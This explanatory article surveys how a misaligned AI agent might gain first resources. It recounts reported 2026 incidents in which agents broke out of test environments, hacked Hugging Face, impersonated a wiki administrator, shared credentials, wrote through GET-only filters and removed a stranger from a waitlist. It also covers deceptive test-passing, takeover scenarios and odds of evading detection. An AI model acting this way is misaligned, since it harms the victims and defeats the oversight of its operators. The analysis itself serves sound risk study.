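# How a misaligned AI might first gain resources: internet requests, hacking, bribery and impersonation

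## What counts as a first step towards resources

An AI model starts with nothing of its own. Its developer runs it on the developer's computers, decides which other systems it can reach, and can switch it off. A misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues aims its developer or user did not intend, could do little about those aims until it gained resources. A resource is anything that lets the system do more than it could at the start, such as money, computing power, an account, useful information or a person willing to help. For a long time, mainly novelists and a small circle of researchers discussed how a misaligned AI might get its first resources. In 2026 the question also became practical, after AI systems under test broke into the computers of real organisations.

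### An agent looks something up

Most of the systems in question are agents. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as write text, whereas a conventional chatbot produces one response at a time. Agents are easy to set up. Tuquero (2026) explains in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* that a person gives a large language model a set of instructions and access to tools such as web search.

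*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an early and very simple agent, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 language model trained to answer questions by searching the web. One sample question was how to train the crows in one's neighbourhood to bring gifts. A program showed the model a text summary containing the question, the passages it had quoted so far, its past actions, part of the current web page, and the number of actions it had left (96 in the crow example). The model replied with one command from a short list: run a search, click a link, find a phrase, quote a passage, scroll, go back, or stop. Any other text was ignored but still counted as an action. The program carried out the command and showed the model an updated summary. This repeated until the model stopped or ran out of actions, and it then wrote an answer from the passages it had collected.

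Those commands are the agent's tools, its only means of affecting anything beyond its own text. The program around the model worked much like a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching anything outside it. The designers deliberately left an opening that let the model send queries to Microsoft's Bing search engine and follow existing web links. The stored list of searches, clicks and quotations is a transcript, the record of an agent's actions and, where the operator keeps it, of its written reasoning. Nakano and colleagues counted this record as an advantage of their design because anyone could inspect the whole browsing process afterwards.

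An agent can look up crows without a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves to a computer system that its holder may enter. But it needs a credential to check its user's email or calendar for the date of their next dental appointment, so somebody has to provide one. Many credentials work for whoever presents them, so an agent that finds one in a forgotten file can often enter wherever the rightful owner can, and the system may not detect anything unusual.

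### Misaligned, misused or merely broken

An AI system can do harm without being misaligned if a person directs it to a harmful end. Richard Ngo's talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* draws the usual distinction between misuse, "humans using AIs to do bad things", and misalignment, "AIs autonomously deciding to ...". A Chinese espionage campaign that came to light in 2025 is a clear case of misuse. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said that Claude automated 80 to 90 percent of the work, according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025). The campaign would have been misuse even if Claude had done all of the work, because people chose the aim.

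Malfunction is also different, because the system fails at its job without pursuing an unintended aim. When the WebGPT researchers asked their model whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, it answered that one can make a wish come true by the power of thought. Nakano and colleagues gave this as an example of the model quoting an unreliable source. Someone might have acted on the wrong answer, but the model gained nothing from it.

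These distinctions are harder to draw when an agent breaks a rule to finish the task it was set. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes a minor example. In August 2026, a man told his AI assistant to book a gym class, and it reserved places several weeks further ahead than the gym allowed. When he then asked it to move him up a waitlist, it found that the booking system let customers cancel each other's reservations, and it used that flaw to remove a stranger from the list.

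Nobody told the agent to remove anyone, so this was not misuse in the ordinary sense. But the man did ask for a place ahead of other people, and if he had added "whatever it takes", much of the responsibility would have been his. The gym's software was faulty because it lacked an ordinary check, but the agent did not malfunction. Whether the agent was misaligned depends on whether "aims its user did not intend" covers the means as well as the end result. If only the end result counts, the agent was not misaligned, because the man wanted a better place and got one. If the means count too, it was misaligned, because he had not intended it to remove a stranger.

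Commentators have divided in much the same way over a far larger case, the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents left a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the answers. One expert told Scientific American that the agent had "not gone rogue" and that its way out was "to cheat, basically". In *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI*, a cybersecurity expert at Loughborough University argued that "capability is not the same thing as intent" and blamed the people who ran the test. The expert said they had measured success by whether the system reached an objective, relaxed the normal controls, and underestimated how good it would be at finding an unexpected path. The blogger Linch was less forgiving in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, comparing the agents to a student who is told to be creative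 in an exam and burgles the professor's house for the answer key. The comparison is a good one because the student's goal, a high mark, is legitimate, but few people would accept that as an excuse for the burglary.

An agent can do these things without a hidden purpose. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told Tuquero that developers train these models to follow users' instructions, and that the instructions sometimes conflict with other things people expect of an agent, such as not hacking into systems. In the same article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell compared such an agent to a chess program that beats him, saying that he may not like the result but the program is only pursuing its objective.

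Transcripts can help show whether an agent knew it was exceeding its assignment. In the Hugging Face attack, agents often noted in their messages that hacking real companies had nothing to do with their assignment, but most of them carried on. One wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope" and then gave reasons to continue, including that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing it, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had got into the live systems of real organisations. The security company Sophos treats these as cases of an AI that did not know its target was real, and a commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) said the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". That defence is fairly persuasive for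 an agent that mistook a real company for part of the exercise, but much weaker for one that had noted that its action was out of scope.

Ngo proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment altogether, which makes some sense from the victim's side, since a company has to repair the same damage either way. The distinction still matters for deciding what to fix. If a person gave the order, one can take action against that person. Otherwise, the remedy lies in how the developer trains and how tightly it confines the agent, and specialists disagree about which deserves more effort. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that AI safety researchers have largely read the year's incidents as a crisis of alignment, while security practitioners have largely blamed companies for skipping basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan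 lean towards the security reading, but they do not regard the control of increasingly capable agents as solved.

It makes sense to judge whether an action is a first step towards resources by the means the agent used. An agent that takes something nobody gave it has expanded what it can do, whether it acted for its own purposes or to complete a user's task, such as booking a gym class.

### Escalation, and how small an early step is

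Nakano and colleagues considered whether WebGPT might do something in the world beyond answering questions, and they judged the risk very low because the model could only search and follow links. They added that a capable enough system "could escalate these privileges", meaning that it could use the access it had to gain access it had not been given, but WebGPT seemed to them far below that level. They did not say how this would happen. The work they cited for the possibility was *Crystal Society*, a 2016 science fiction novel by Max Harms, which suggests that escalation seemed remote at the time.

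The gym agent is a real but tiny example. It had legitimate permission to manage one man's bookings and used it to gain power over somebody else's. Credentials make larger steps possible. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents reached a limited set of internal data and some service credentials, which programs use to identify themselves to one another. Each credential may give the intruder access to a system it could not enter before.

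An early step of this kind is much smaller than a takeover. It might gain the AI a place on a waitlist, an account or a few datasets. Much of it can also be undone. According to the IT security company Conscia, Hugging Face rebuilt the machines that the agents had compromised, replaced the credentials, and found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. Some effects can't be undone, however, since replacing a key does not retrieve data that an intruder has already copied.

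More fundamentally, an early step differs from a takeover because it still depends on systems that other people run. A provider can close the AI's account, and the owner of a rented server can shut it down. After a takeover, those people could no longer withdraw the AI's access.

Kapoor and Narayanan find some reassurance in the record, because the behaviour of "rogue" agents became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were incompetent at hiding their traces. This is true of the known incidents, but people can only learn of incidents that leave traces, so the known ones will tend to involve clumsy agents. Even so, Hugging Face needed days to notice the attack, and OpenAI took longer to realise that its own agents were behind it.

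### Breaking in, breaking out and what has not happened yet

People now use words such as "escape" and "rogue" for events as minor as the gym booking and as serious as the end of human control. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut (2026) worried that people who use these words loosely will misunderstand each other, and will overreact in some ways and underreact in others. He proposed separating four types of activity: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration.

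Breaking in means entering someone else's system without permission. Sourbut treats it as a familiar problem that long predates AI. Anything on the internet can in principle be broken into by technical means or trickery, and criminals, viruses and phishing messages already do damage that he puts at trillions of dollars a year worldwide. He still calls the problem largely manageable, because defenders spend much of their time finding weaknesses at least as soon as attackers do and repairing them.

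Breaking out means leaving one's own sandbox. The Hugging Face attack, Sourbut's running example, involved both breaking out and breaking in, because OpenAI's agents had to get out of their test environment before they could get into anyone else's systems. One can happen without the other. Anthropic's three incidents did not involve the kind of exploit that OpenAI's agents used to get out. Similarly, an incident at Meta came from a misconfigured test environment, not from a model breaking out of its sandbox, according to Live Science's *Why is AI going on a hacking spree?*. Headlines about AI "escaping" tend to omit this difference, which matters because the developer has to strengthen the sandbox in one case and configure it correctly in the other.

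In a full escape, as people commonly use the phrase, the model would run somewhere its developer could not reach. An agent that has only broken out may be able to reach the internet, but its model still runs on the developer's computers, where the developer can stop it. The idea of insider infiltration comes from personnel security, where the threat is an employee who already has access. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) argues that lessons from handling human insiders also apply to AI systems that an organisation has let into its own work.

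In October 2026, Sourbut judged that breaking in and breaking out had already happened, while full escape and insider infiltration remained "hypothetical but perhaps nearby". This looks right for full escape, but is less clear for insider infiltration, where the answer depends on how the term is defined. OpenAI disclosed that before the Hugging Face attack its agents had spent weeks exploiting the company's own testing infrastructure, where they left one another messages containing exploits and credentials. Those agents were inside the company's systems, but they were there as test subjects and did not hold a position of trust. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied what models could get away with inside OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. As Robert Wiblin summarises it, METR concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity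 to start "minimal rogue deployments", meaning sets of copies that run without the knowledge or control of the people responsible for them. Because this conclusion concerns what models could do, it does not contradict Sourbut, and it gives some support to his "perhaps nearby".

### Four routes

Sourbut's types describe where an agent ends up. Most discussion of what it exploits to get there concerns four routes.

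Internet requests exploit a technical convention that not every website follows: a GET request, the ordinary message a browser sends to fetch a page, should change nothing on the server. An agent with permission only to read may therefore find that it can also write. Hacking exploits a software flaw, such as the missing check in the gym's booking system. Bribery exploits a person's self-interest by offering them a benefit to breach a duty they owe to others. Impersonation exploits the trust of a person or computer system, with the agent posing as a person, organisation or authorised account. Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents under evaluation did this in 2026 on an old German-language wiki they were using as a message board, where they made edits under a name almost indistinguishable from an administrator's.

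A defender's options depend largely on what the agent exploits. A software owner can fix a flaw permanently. A convention works only if many website owners each follow it, and no software update can remove an employee's debts or a colleague's readiness to believe a plausible message. An agent can also combine routes. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model took unsanctioned actions that included creating fake profiles and attacking service providers, according to Fortune. An agent could acquire money by any of the four routes and then spend it on computing power or further bribes.

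## The argument that a little access can be turned into more

In the cases described so far, AI systems gained small things, such as a place on a waitlist or a few credentials. The larger worry is about what a more capable system could do next. Writers on AI risk have argued since at least 2008 that it could use a small gain to get a bigger one, and then do the same again. They put the argument in different ways, but most versions rest on four claims:

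1. Some AI systems will have aims that extra resources would serve.
2. Some of those systems will have contact with computer networks or with people.
3. An AI can exchange one resource for another, for example by paying a person who then opens an account for it.
4. It can do this often enough, before anyone notices and stops it, that closing its original access no longer ends the matter.

Much of the literature argues for a larger conclusion than that a little access can be turned into more. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out six claims that might all come true by 2070. First, it becomes possible to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at important tasks. Second, people have strong incentives to build them. Third, systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems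 that sometimes do but still look attractive to use. Fourth, some deployed systems seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. Fifth, some of this power-seeking grows until humanity permanently loses control. Sixth, that loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith put the chance of all six at about 5 percent, and a year later at more than 10 percent.

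The four claims are more modest, because they could all be true of an AI that gets some money and a few servers but never comes close to threatening humanity.

### Why an AI would have a use for resources

One of the earliest examples is a chess-playing robot in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture. Omohundro asked what the robot would do if it were powerful enough and cared only about chess. It would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it could then play no more chess, and a reason to take resources, because they would help it play. Nothing in its goal would give it a reason to avoid hurting people. Omohundro expected it to break into other machines, copy itself and steal. In the accompanying paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he defined "drives" as tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them, which leaves open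 how hard they are to counteract.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the idea widely known in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, under the name instrumental convergence. Some means, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, are useful for almost any end. Bostrom argued that we can therefore expect an intelligent agent to pursue them, even if we don't know its final goal. Even an AI whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi would often have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources, because it could use them to calculate more digits.

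But something can be useful to have without being worth the trouble of getting. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that a billion dollars would help most people with their goals, yet most people sensibly don't try to become billionaires, because of the time it would take and the likelihood of failure. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and accumulate resources, since that would delay the milk.

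Gallow then tests Bostrom's idea with decision theory. An agent's desires are represented by a function that gives each possible world a number, which is higher the better that world satisfies them. Gallow supposes that this function is drawn at random from all such functions, and asks whether the agent is more likely to choose a particular act than chance, which is 1/n if there are n acts. Gallow finds that a rational agent would lean towards acts that leave less to luck, preserve its current desires, or give it more choices later, but finds no general lean towards survival or acquiring resources.

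Alexander Turner and colleagues have a mathematical result on the other side. They defined the power of a situation as its average value across a wide range of possible goals, and proved that the best strategies for randomly chosen goals tend to lead to situations with high power. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) cites this work in support of instrumental convergence. The result is closer to Gallow's than it sounds, because both involve a preference for keeping options open. Gallow denies that having more choices later is the same as having power in any ordinary sense, but accepts that the two may coincide in particular decisions. They seem to coincide in the case of money, because its main use is to give its owner more choices.

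The dispute is also partly about how many agents would behave this way. Bostrom was arguing about what would happen by default, so he needed the claim to hold for a wide range of goals. The argument about first steps requires only that some AI systems have enough use for resources to make getting them worthwhile. Gallow's milk example does little to rule that out.

The argument also depends on what sort of agent the AI is. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives an example involving utility maximisers, agents that always do whatever scores highest on a fixed scale of outcomes. One person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. They could in principle agree on red cubes, but each has a reason to control anything that gives leverage over the result, which in the extreme is everything. An agent with looser or more limited goals need not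 want to control everything, and it is far from obvious that today's language models resemble utility maximisers.

Ngo and colleagues explain how training might lead an AI to seek resources without anyone intending it. Training rewards a model for doing well at tasks, and many real tasks require acquiring resources. It could therefore reinforce acquisition itself, much as evolution gave humans a desire for social approval because approval tended to go with reproductive success. Ngo and colleagues cite early evidence from two sets of experiments. In one, language models trained to score highly in text-based games took the most power-seeking actions. In the other, larger models with more of a certain kind of training expressed a greater desire to acquire resources. Both tests were staged, and the second recorded only what the models wrote about themselves.

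The real incidents of 2026 look more mundane. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to do well in a test, and as far as anyone knows they had no further use for power. Sceptics can fairly say that no one has yet caught an AI building up resources for some long-term purpose of its own. But the agents did take credentials that were useful for the test, as instrumental convergence would lead one to expect of an agent with a narrow aim. Stuart Russell illustrates the idea with the line "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", and Ngo and colleagues add that survival would then matter only until the coffee arrived. The incidents are therefore good evidence that an agent will take resources when its task seems to call for them, but not much evidence that it would go on taking them afterwards.

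### Whether people can withhold access

An AI with no connection to anything could not act on any aim, so an obvious answer is to give it as little access as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor defended a version of this in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They describe two steps, in which rising capability gives AI systems more power, and more power leads to a loss of control. They say people who worry about superintelligence have mostly given up on preventing the first step, and try instead to make sure that a very powerful AI would be benevolent. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop a capable AI from becoming powerful.

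Most methods for limiting the harm an AI can do with its access come from ordinary engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, from computer security, each user or program gets only the access it needs for its task. Monitoring alerts a person when a system departs from its expected behaviour. A circuit breaker halts a process automatically when it crosses a preset limit. Stock exchanges use them to pause trading, and a sudden crash in 2010 led to new ones. Automated trading may have contributed to that crash. Designers can also make actions reversible, so that a person can undo a mistake. These measures do not require anyone to know the AI's aims, which is a considerable advantage when nobody can reliably determine them.

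The difficulty is that access also makes an agent useful. Carlsmith took seriously the idea that nobody would knowingly release a dangerous AI. If engineers could not build planes that stay in the air, he wrote, we would expect people to avoid flying, not to crash constantly. A cleaning robot that killed people's cats would not sell. He was more concerned about systems that behave well enough to look like good products. A company might release one for profit or prestige, or because it feared a competitor would do so first, and it might sincerely believe the system was safe.

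Testing might not correct that belief. In a story from Bostrom's book, as retold by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, a research team tests an advanced AI in a sandbox, finds nothing wrong and connects it to the internet. The AI had behaved well because it had worked out that it needed to pass the tests. Ngo and colleagues describe how training could encourage this. An AI with a long-term aim would have two reasons to behave well during training: its developers would be more likely to trust and deploy it, and training would be less likely to change its aim. Its developers could then learn little from its good behaviour about what it would do later.

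This would require the AI to recognise when it was in training, or at least to detect some difference between training and other situations. Ngo and colleagues ran a simple test of a related ability on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. They showed it news articles and asked whether each could have been in the text it was trained on, and it answered correctly every time. This task was much easier than recognising a safety test, and they did not present the result as proof that GPT-4 could recognise one.

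An AI might also gain contact with the outside world without anyone deciding to grant it. Carlsmith calls this "unintentional deployment", where a system still in development breaks out of its environment or finds another way to influence the world. This was speculation in 2021, but OpenAI's agents have since broken out of a test environment.

Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that convenience works against their approach. If a person has to approve every action, they write, much of the benefit of automation disappears, and the person either starts approving actions without checking them or loses business to a less careful competitor. They call handing over larger tasks from start to finish "an ever-present temptation", although they expect the errors of poorly controlled AI to make it bad business. Since people now routinely connect agents to their email, files and company servers, there is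 little doubt that some AI systems will have contact with the outside world, but people can still decide how much access each one gets.

### Turning one resource into another

A stolen password gives an AI access only to whatever it opens, so to gain more, the AI has to convert that access into something else. 80,000 Hours lists seven techniques that a power-seeking AI might use: hacking, gaining money, persuading or coercing people, gaining wider social influence, developing new technology, improving its own capabilities, and acquiring the means to destroy. One technique can help with another. Hacking can bring in money, which can be used to pay people or buy computing power. An AI that is good at deceiving people would find most of these techniques easier.

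In a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky described in detail how an AI could turn a little access into more. He deliberately assumed an AI no cleverer than a skilled human working remotely from a computer. It might break into enough servers to run a few copies of itself, recruit some human allies and begin to make money, which would pay for more servers and more copies. The allies could rent property and equipment in their own names. Karnofsky suggested that, from outside, this might look like a group of people renting servers to trade on the financial markets. He used the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks" to describe a world in which plenty of computing power is for sale and any AI that can pay for it can make more copies of itself.

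Unlike a human workforce, an AI can be copied once it is trained, and running a copy takes far less computing than training the model did. Karnofsky assumed that training would take 10^30 operations and that one copy would need 10^14 operations per second. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run 300 million copies for a year each, equivalent to roughly 6 percent of the world's working-age population. But these figures assume a developer's enormous stock of computers. An AI with a few rented servers could run only a tiny fraction of that number, and finding enough computing power would be one of its main obstacles.

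Other obstacles are social. Banks want to know who their customers are, companies have procedures, and people are suspicious of strangers who offer them easy money. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that a new technology changes the world only as fast as organisations change around it. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years, until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not become much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They note that many persuasion experiments ask people to give up nothing, or only a small sum such as a £20 bonus.

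*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, replied directly to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and disputed six of their theses, the first of which was that advanced AI will spread slowly. The group forecasts a profound jump in AI capabilities. Members of the two camps have also debated in person. Much of this argument concerns how fast legitimate businesses will adopt AI, and it bears only partly on a misaligned AI trying to acquire resources. Such an AI can use existing services that sell to anyone with a working account, without waiting for a factory to reorganise. But if businesses adopt AI slowly, fewer agents will hold valuable access to begin with.

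The prediction about persuasion also leaves out a major case, because an AI that pays people is not asking them to act against their self-interest. In an early staged test that Ngo and colleagues mention, a GPT-4 model got a worker on an odd-jobs website to help it with a CAPTCHA, pretending to have a visual impairment. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on Rentahuman.ai, a platform where AI agents hire people for physical tasks and pay them in cryptocurrency. One agent offered $100 to anyone who would stand in a crowded place with a sign saying an AI had paid them to hold it. The Decoder thought the platform was probably a joke, and did not suggest that the agents were disobeying their owners. But the platform's founder reported 10,000 users within 48 hours, which suggests that some people would not be put off by working for an AI.

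None of this shows that an AI could get all the way from a first credential to a growing business. Each exchange along the way is fairly ordinary, and human criminals make similar ones all the time. But each also tends to involve another party, such as a bank, a landlord or a hired helper, who may become suspicious and report it. Friction slows an AI down, but it matters more because it gives people more chances to catch the AI.

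### Getting far enough before anyone stops it

Omohundro's robot gave no thought to being discovered, but a more strategic AI would. Carlsmith compares a misaligned AI with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the cleanup. A capable AI with a reason to keep its gains would work against the people trying to remove them. Carlsmith therefore thinks an engineered virus is a better comparison than a crashed plane, because a virus that has left the laboratory becomes harder to contain the longer it spreads.

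One reader of the 80,000 Hours article called takeover the least convincing part of the argument about AI risk. The reader argued that knowledge comes from trial and error, and no one can rehearse taking over the world, so the AI will make mistakes. If it moves slowly, other AI systems with different goals will have time to emerge and interfere. Once people discover it, it will face a war against the rest of the planet, and unlike humans, it needs electricity. This is a good objection to stories in which everyone suddenly dies, but it has less force against an AI that wants only a modest foothold, because the AI can practise on many small targets.

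Discovery can also take a long time. In 2022 human thieves took about $624 million in cryptocurrency from the Ronin Network, one of the largest thefts of its kind, and according to 80,000 Hours nobody noticed for six days. A few rented servers would attract far less attention than a theft of that size.

Karnofsky expected some warning signs but doubted that people would act on them in time. He compared the situation to a civil war, which usually has warning signs, yet people go from not fighting to fighting quite quickly once they see a chance of success. In his scenario, people occasionally catch an AI stealing or lying, and the world keeps using AI anyway. In Bostrom's story, warnings fail in a subtler way. Early systems cause accidents, engineers improve them, and the accidents stop. People conclude that more capable systems are safer, but the most capable one has merely learned to avoid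 behaviour that gets noticed.

Carlsmith made the same point more cautiously. He wrote that as misaligned systems get better at predicting the consequences of their actions, we should expect them to make fewer mistakes that lead people to detect and correct them, other things being equal. But he added that people may also get better at detection. The evidence from the 2026 cases is mixed. People discovered the agents that attacked Hugging Face and could read much of what those agents had written to one another, but it took them days.

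Being unable to read an AI's reasoning would be a serious loss. In the best-known recent takeover story, an AI called Sable reasons in raw numbers instead of words, so nobody can simply read its transcripts. The story fills the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. SuperSummary's study guide to the book recounts how a company called Galvanic finishes training Sable, a reasoning model. The story starts with Galvanic giving Sable a large set of maths problems, and later includes a global pandemic. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the makers of a video version changed some of Sable's abilities because the most powerful models of the time lacked them, though models might plausibly gain them within a few years.

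A story can show how the steps might fit together, but not how likely they are. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu called their critique *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, and 80,000 Hours recommends it in *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* Yudkowsky's case does not depend on Sable's route. In *AGI Ruin*, an earlier list of reasons for pessimism, he wrote that nothing guarantees that events will happen slowly enough for people to react. That is true, but events could still happen slowly.

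Defenders will have AI too, which should help them notice and respond, though this may depend on whether that AI is loyal to them. In the discussion of *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, which concerns a fictional forecast of AI development, one commenter pointed out that the defensive technology in that scenario would come from AI. If the best AI systems were all allied, they could fail to produce the defences that mattered, or produce poor ones. The commenter thought that AI could protect people only in a world with many independent AI systems, and doubted that more companies would be enough, because they would all train their models on similar data with similar methods.

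### The odds of succeeding before being caught

A simple calculation helps to show what this last disagreement turns on. Suppose that an AI makes repeated attempts to gain a foothold. On each attempt it succeeds with probability s, defenders catch and stop it with probability d, and otherwise nothing comes of the attempt and it can try again. It succeeds on the first attempt with probability s, on the second with probability (1 − s − d)s, on the third with probability (1 − s − d)²s, and so on. Adding these up gives the chance that success comes before capture:

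s / (s + d)

Suppose, for illustration, that s is 1 percent and d is 4 percent. The AI fails in 99 of every 100 attempts, and defenders are four times as likely to stop it as it is to succeed. It still has a 1/(1 + 4) = 20 percent chance of gaining a foothold before defenders stop it. It takes an average of 20 attempts for one of these outcomes to happen.

The overall chance of success depends only on the ratio of s to d. If both were ten times smaller, the chance would still be 20 percent, though the contest would take about 200 attempts. A low success rate therefore offers little protection unless defenders also notice a large share of the failures. With s at 1 percent, they could hold the overall chance down to 1 percent only by catching every failed attempt. This is a good reason to investigate even clumsy, failed attempts, which are easy to dismiss because they did no harm.

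The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, so that s and d stay the same however many have gone before, and that catching the AI ends its attempts. Neither assumption holds well when there are many agents. Suppose that ten agents try separately, each with a 20 percent chance of success, and that catching one does not stop the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. If the developer shuts down all ten after catching any one of them, the chance falls back to roughly 20 percent, because the ten agents are then equivalent to a single agent that makes its attempts faster.

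Agents can also learn from one another's failures, as OpenAI's agents could when they left messages containing exploits and credentials. If shared lessons raise s from 1 to 4 percent after the first ten attempts, the overall chance of success rises from 20 to about 38 percent. Defenders can learn too, but only from attempts they notice. If they raise d from 4 to 9 percent after the first ten attempts, while s stays at 1 percent, the overall chance falls from 20 to about 14 percent. The chance of success therefore depends heavily on who learns faster.

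A foothold is also only one step. If an AI had to obtain, say, money, then a human helper, then computing power, with the same 20 percent chance at each step, it would complete all three less than 1 percent of the time. Sceptics who stress the friction in banks and institutions are in effect pointing to these extra steps. Karnofsky would reply that later steps are easier, because an AI that already has money and helpers can make more attempts and hide them better.

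## Internet requests: when permission to read becomes a way to write

A developer who wants an agent to do research without affecting anything can give it read-only access to the web, which is permission to fetch information but not to change it. This limit holds only if fetching a page never changes anything on the site. In spring 2026, agents at OpenAI found some sites where it did, and left thousands of messages for one another while they were supposed to be looking things up.

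### What a web request does

When someone opens a web page, their browser sends a request to a server, the computer that holds the page. The request contains an address and a method, which indicates what the sender wants done. A GET request retrieves a page, while a POST request usually sends something to the server, such as a comment typed into a form. A developer can therefore try to enforce read-only access with a filter that allows only GET requests.

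*HTTP Semantics* (2022), an internet standard published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, classes GET as a "safe" method, meaning that someone who sends a GET request is not asking the server to change anything. The server may still change something, because it runs whatever program its owner has installed. If fetching an address would delete a page, the standard requires the site's owner to disable that behaviour, but nobody checks whether owners comply.

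A program with no aims of its own exposed this weakness in 2005. Google's Web Accelerator tried to speed up browsing by fetching the pages a user seemed likely to visit next, before the user clicked. Some web applications had built their "delete" buttons as ordinary links, so the accelerator followed those too, and some people lost their data. The accelerator was doing what the standard allowed. The applications were at fault because they deleted data in response to requests meant only for reading it.

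Much old software has a similar flaw. A server can receive instructions in the address of a request or in the contents of a form, and older programming tools often merged the two, so programs could not easily distinguish them. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, traces the 2026 incident to wiki software with this flaw, first written more than 23 years ago. Willison helped to create Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, and recalls that it originally merged the two as well, which "may have been my idea". Django's developers removed the feature in 2008 and dropped its replacement in 2015. But updating a toolkit does not fix a site that was built in 2003 and has hardly been changed since.

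Even a site that follows the convention receives information from each GET request. When someone uses a search engine, for example, the address usually contains the search terms, and the company that runs the engine can read them. An agent with read-only access can therefore send short texts to the owners of the sites it visits. To leave a message for another agent, it also needs a site that will store the text and show it to later visitors.

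### What the WebGPT researchers foresaw

Nakano and colleagues discussed the risks of live web access in their 2021 paper on WebGPT, an early question-answering agent. Their main example was that if the model could fill in forms, it could edit a Wikipedia article to create a reliable-looking source and then quote that source in its answer.

Training could have produced this behaviour by accident, without the model planning to deceive anyone. The researchers collected about 21,500 comparisons in which people judged which of two answers was better, and trained a second model to predict those judgements, so that its predictions could be used as a score. People preferred answers with trustworthy sources, so an answer that relied on a convincing planted source might score well. None of the people who showed the model how to browse would have edited Wikipedia for this purpose. But reinforcement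 learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores highly, would probably have strengthened the trick if the model had ever tried it by chance.

The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question, and the scoring model picked one. The scoring model could still have favoured an answer with a planted source, but this would not have taught WebGPT to plant another, because this version did not use reinforcement learning. Each answer could take up to 100 browsing actions, so a single question could lead to as many as 6,400, many of them on live websites.

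Nakano and colleagues judged the risk to be very low because WebGPT could only search and follow links. Following a link normally sends a GET request, so their judgement relied partly on websites honouring the convention that GET requests don't change anything. WebGPT also had to choose links by their number on the page and could not write an address of its own. It might have set off a badly designed "delete" link, as Google's accelerator did, but it had no obvious way to put its own words on a website. The judgement looks sound for WebGPT, though it would not carry over to an agent that can request any address.

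The researchers did not expect it to carry over to much more capable models either. They argued that the more capable a model is, the better the evidence of safety its developer should need before connecting it to the web, whether in training or for public release. They also suggested tripwire tests to catch exploitative behaviour early. A tripwire is a decoy or alarm that no legitimate action should trigger. For a browsing agent, it might be a web form the agent has no reason to submit.

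Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, recalls that some people used to suggest making an AI safe by restricting it to GET requests. There was a reasonable case for this when models were weak. The restriction is simple, blocks nearly every ordinary way of posting or buying something, and still allows useful research. A model that could barely navigate a search page was unlikely to find the exceptions. But the filter checks only a request's method and cannot detect what the receiving server will do with it. This weakness became much more serious as models improved, because an agent searching for an exception needs to find only one among a great many servers.

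### The German wiki incident

On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. After the attack on Hugging Face, they had looked for other traces of AI agents on the internet. According to Willison, they asked Kimi K3, a publicly available AI model, what kinds of software might accept changes through GET requests. Its suggestions included forums and early wikis, which are websites that visitors can edit, and they searched for examples. They found about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's.

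The researchers' best guess is that the agents had been doing a timed look-up task inside OpenAI. *Agents coordinating without being told to*, a summary of the report by the technology company noze, describes a series of questions about US statistics with deadlines of a few seconds. The agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. Nobody had asked them to work together or directed them to the wiki.

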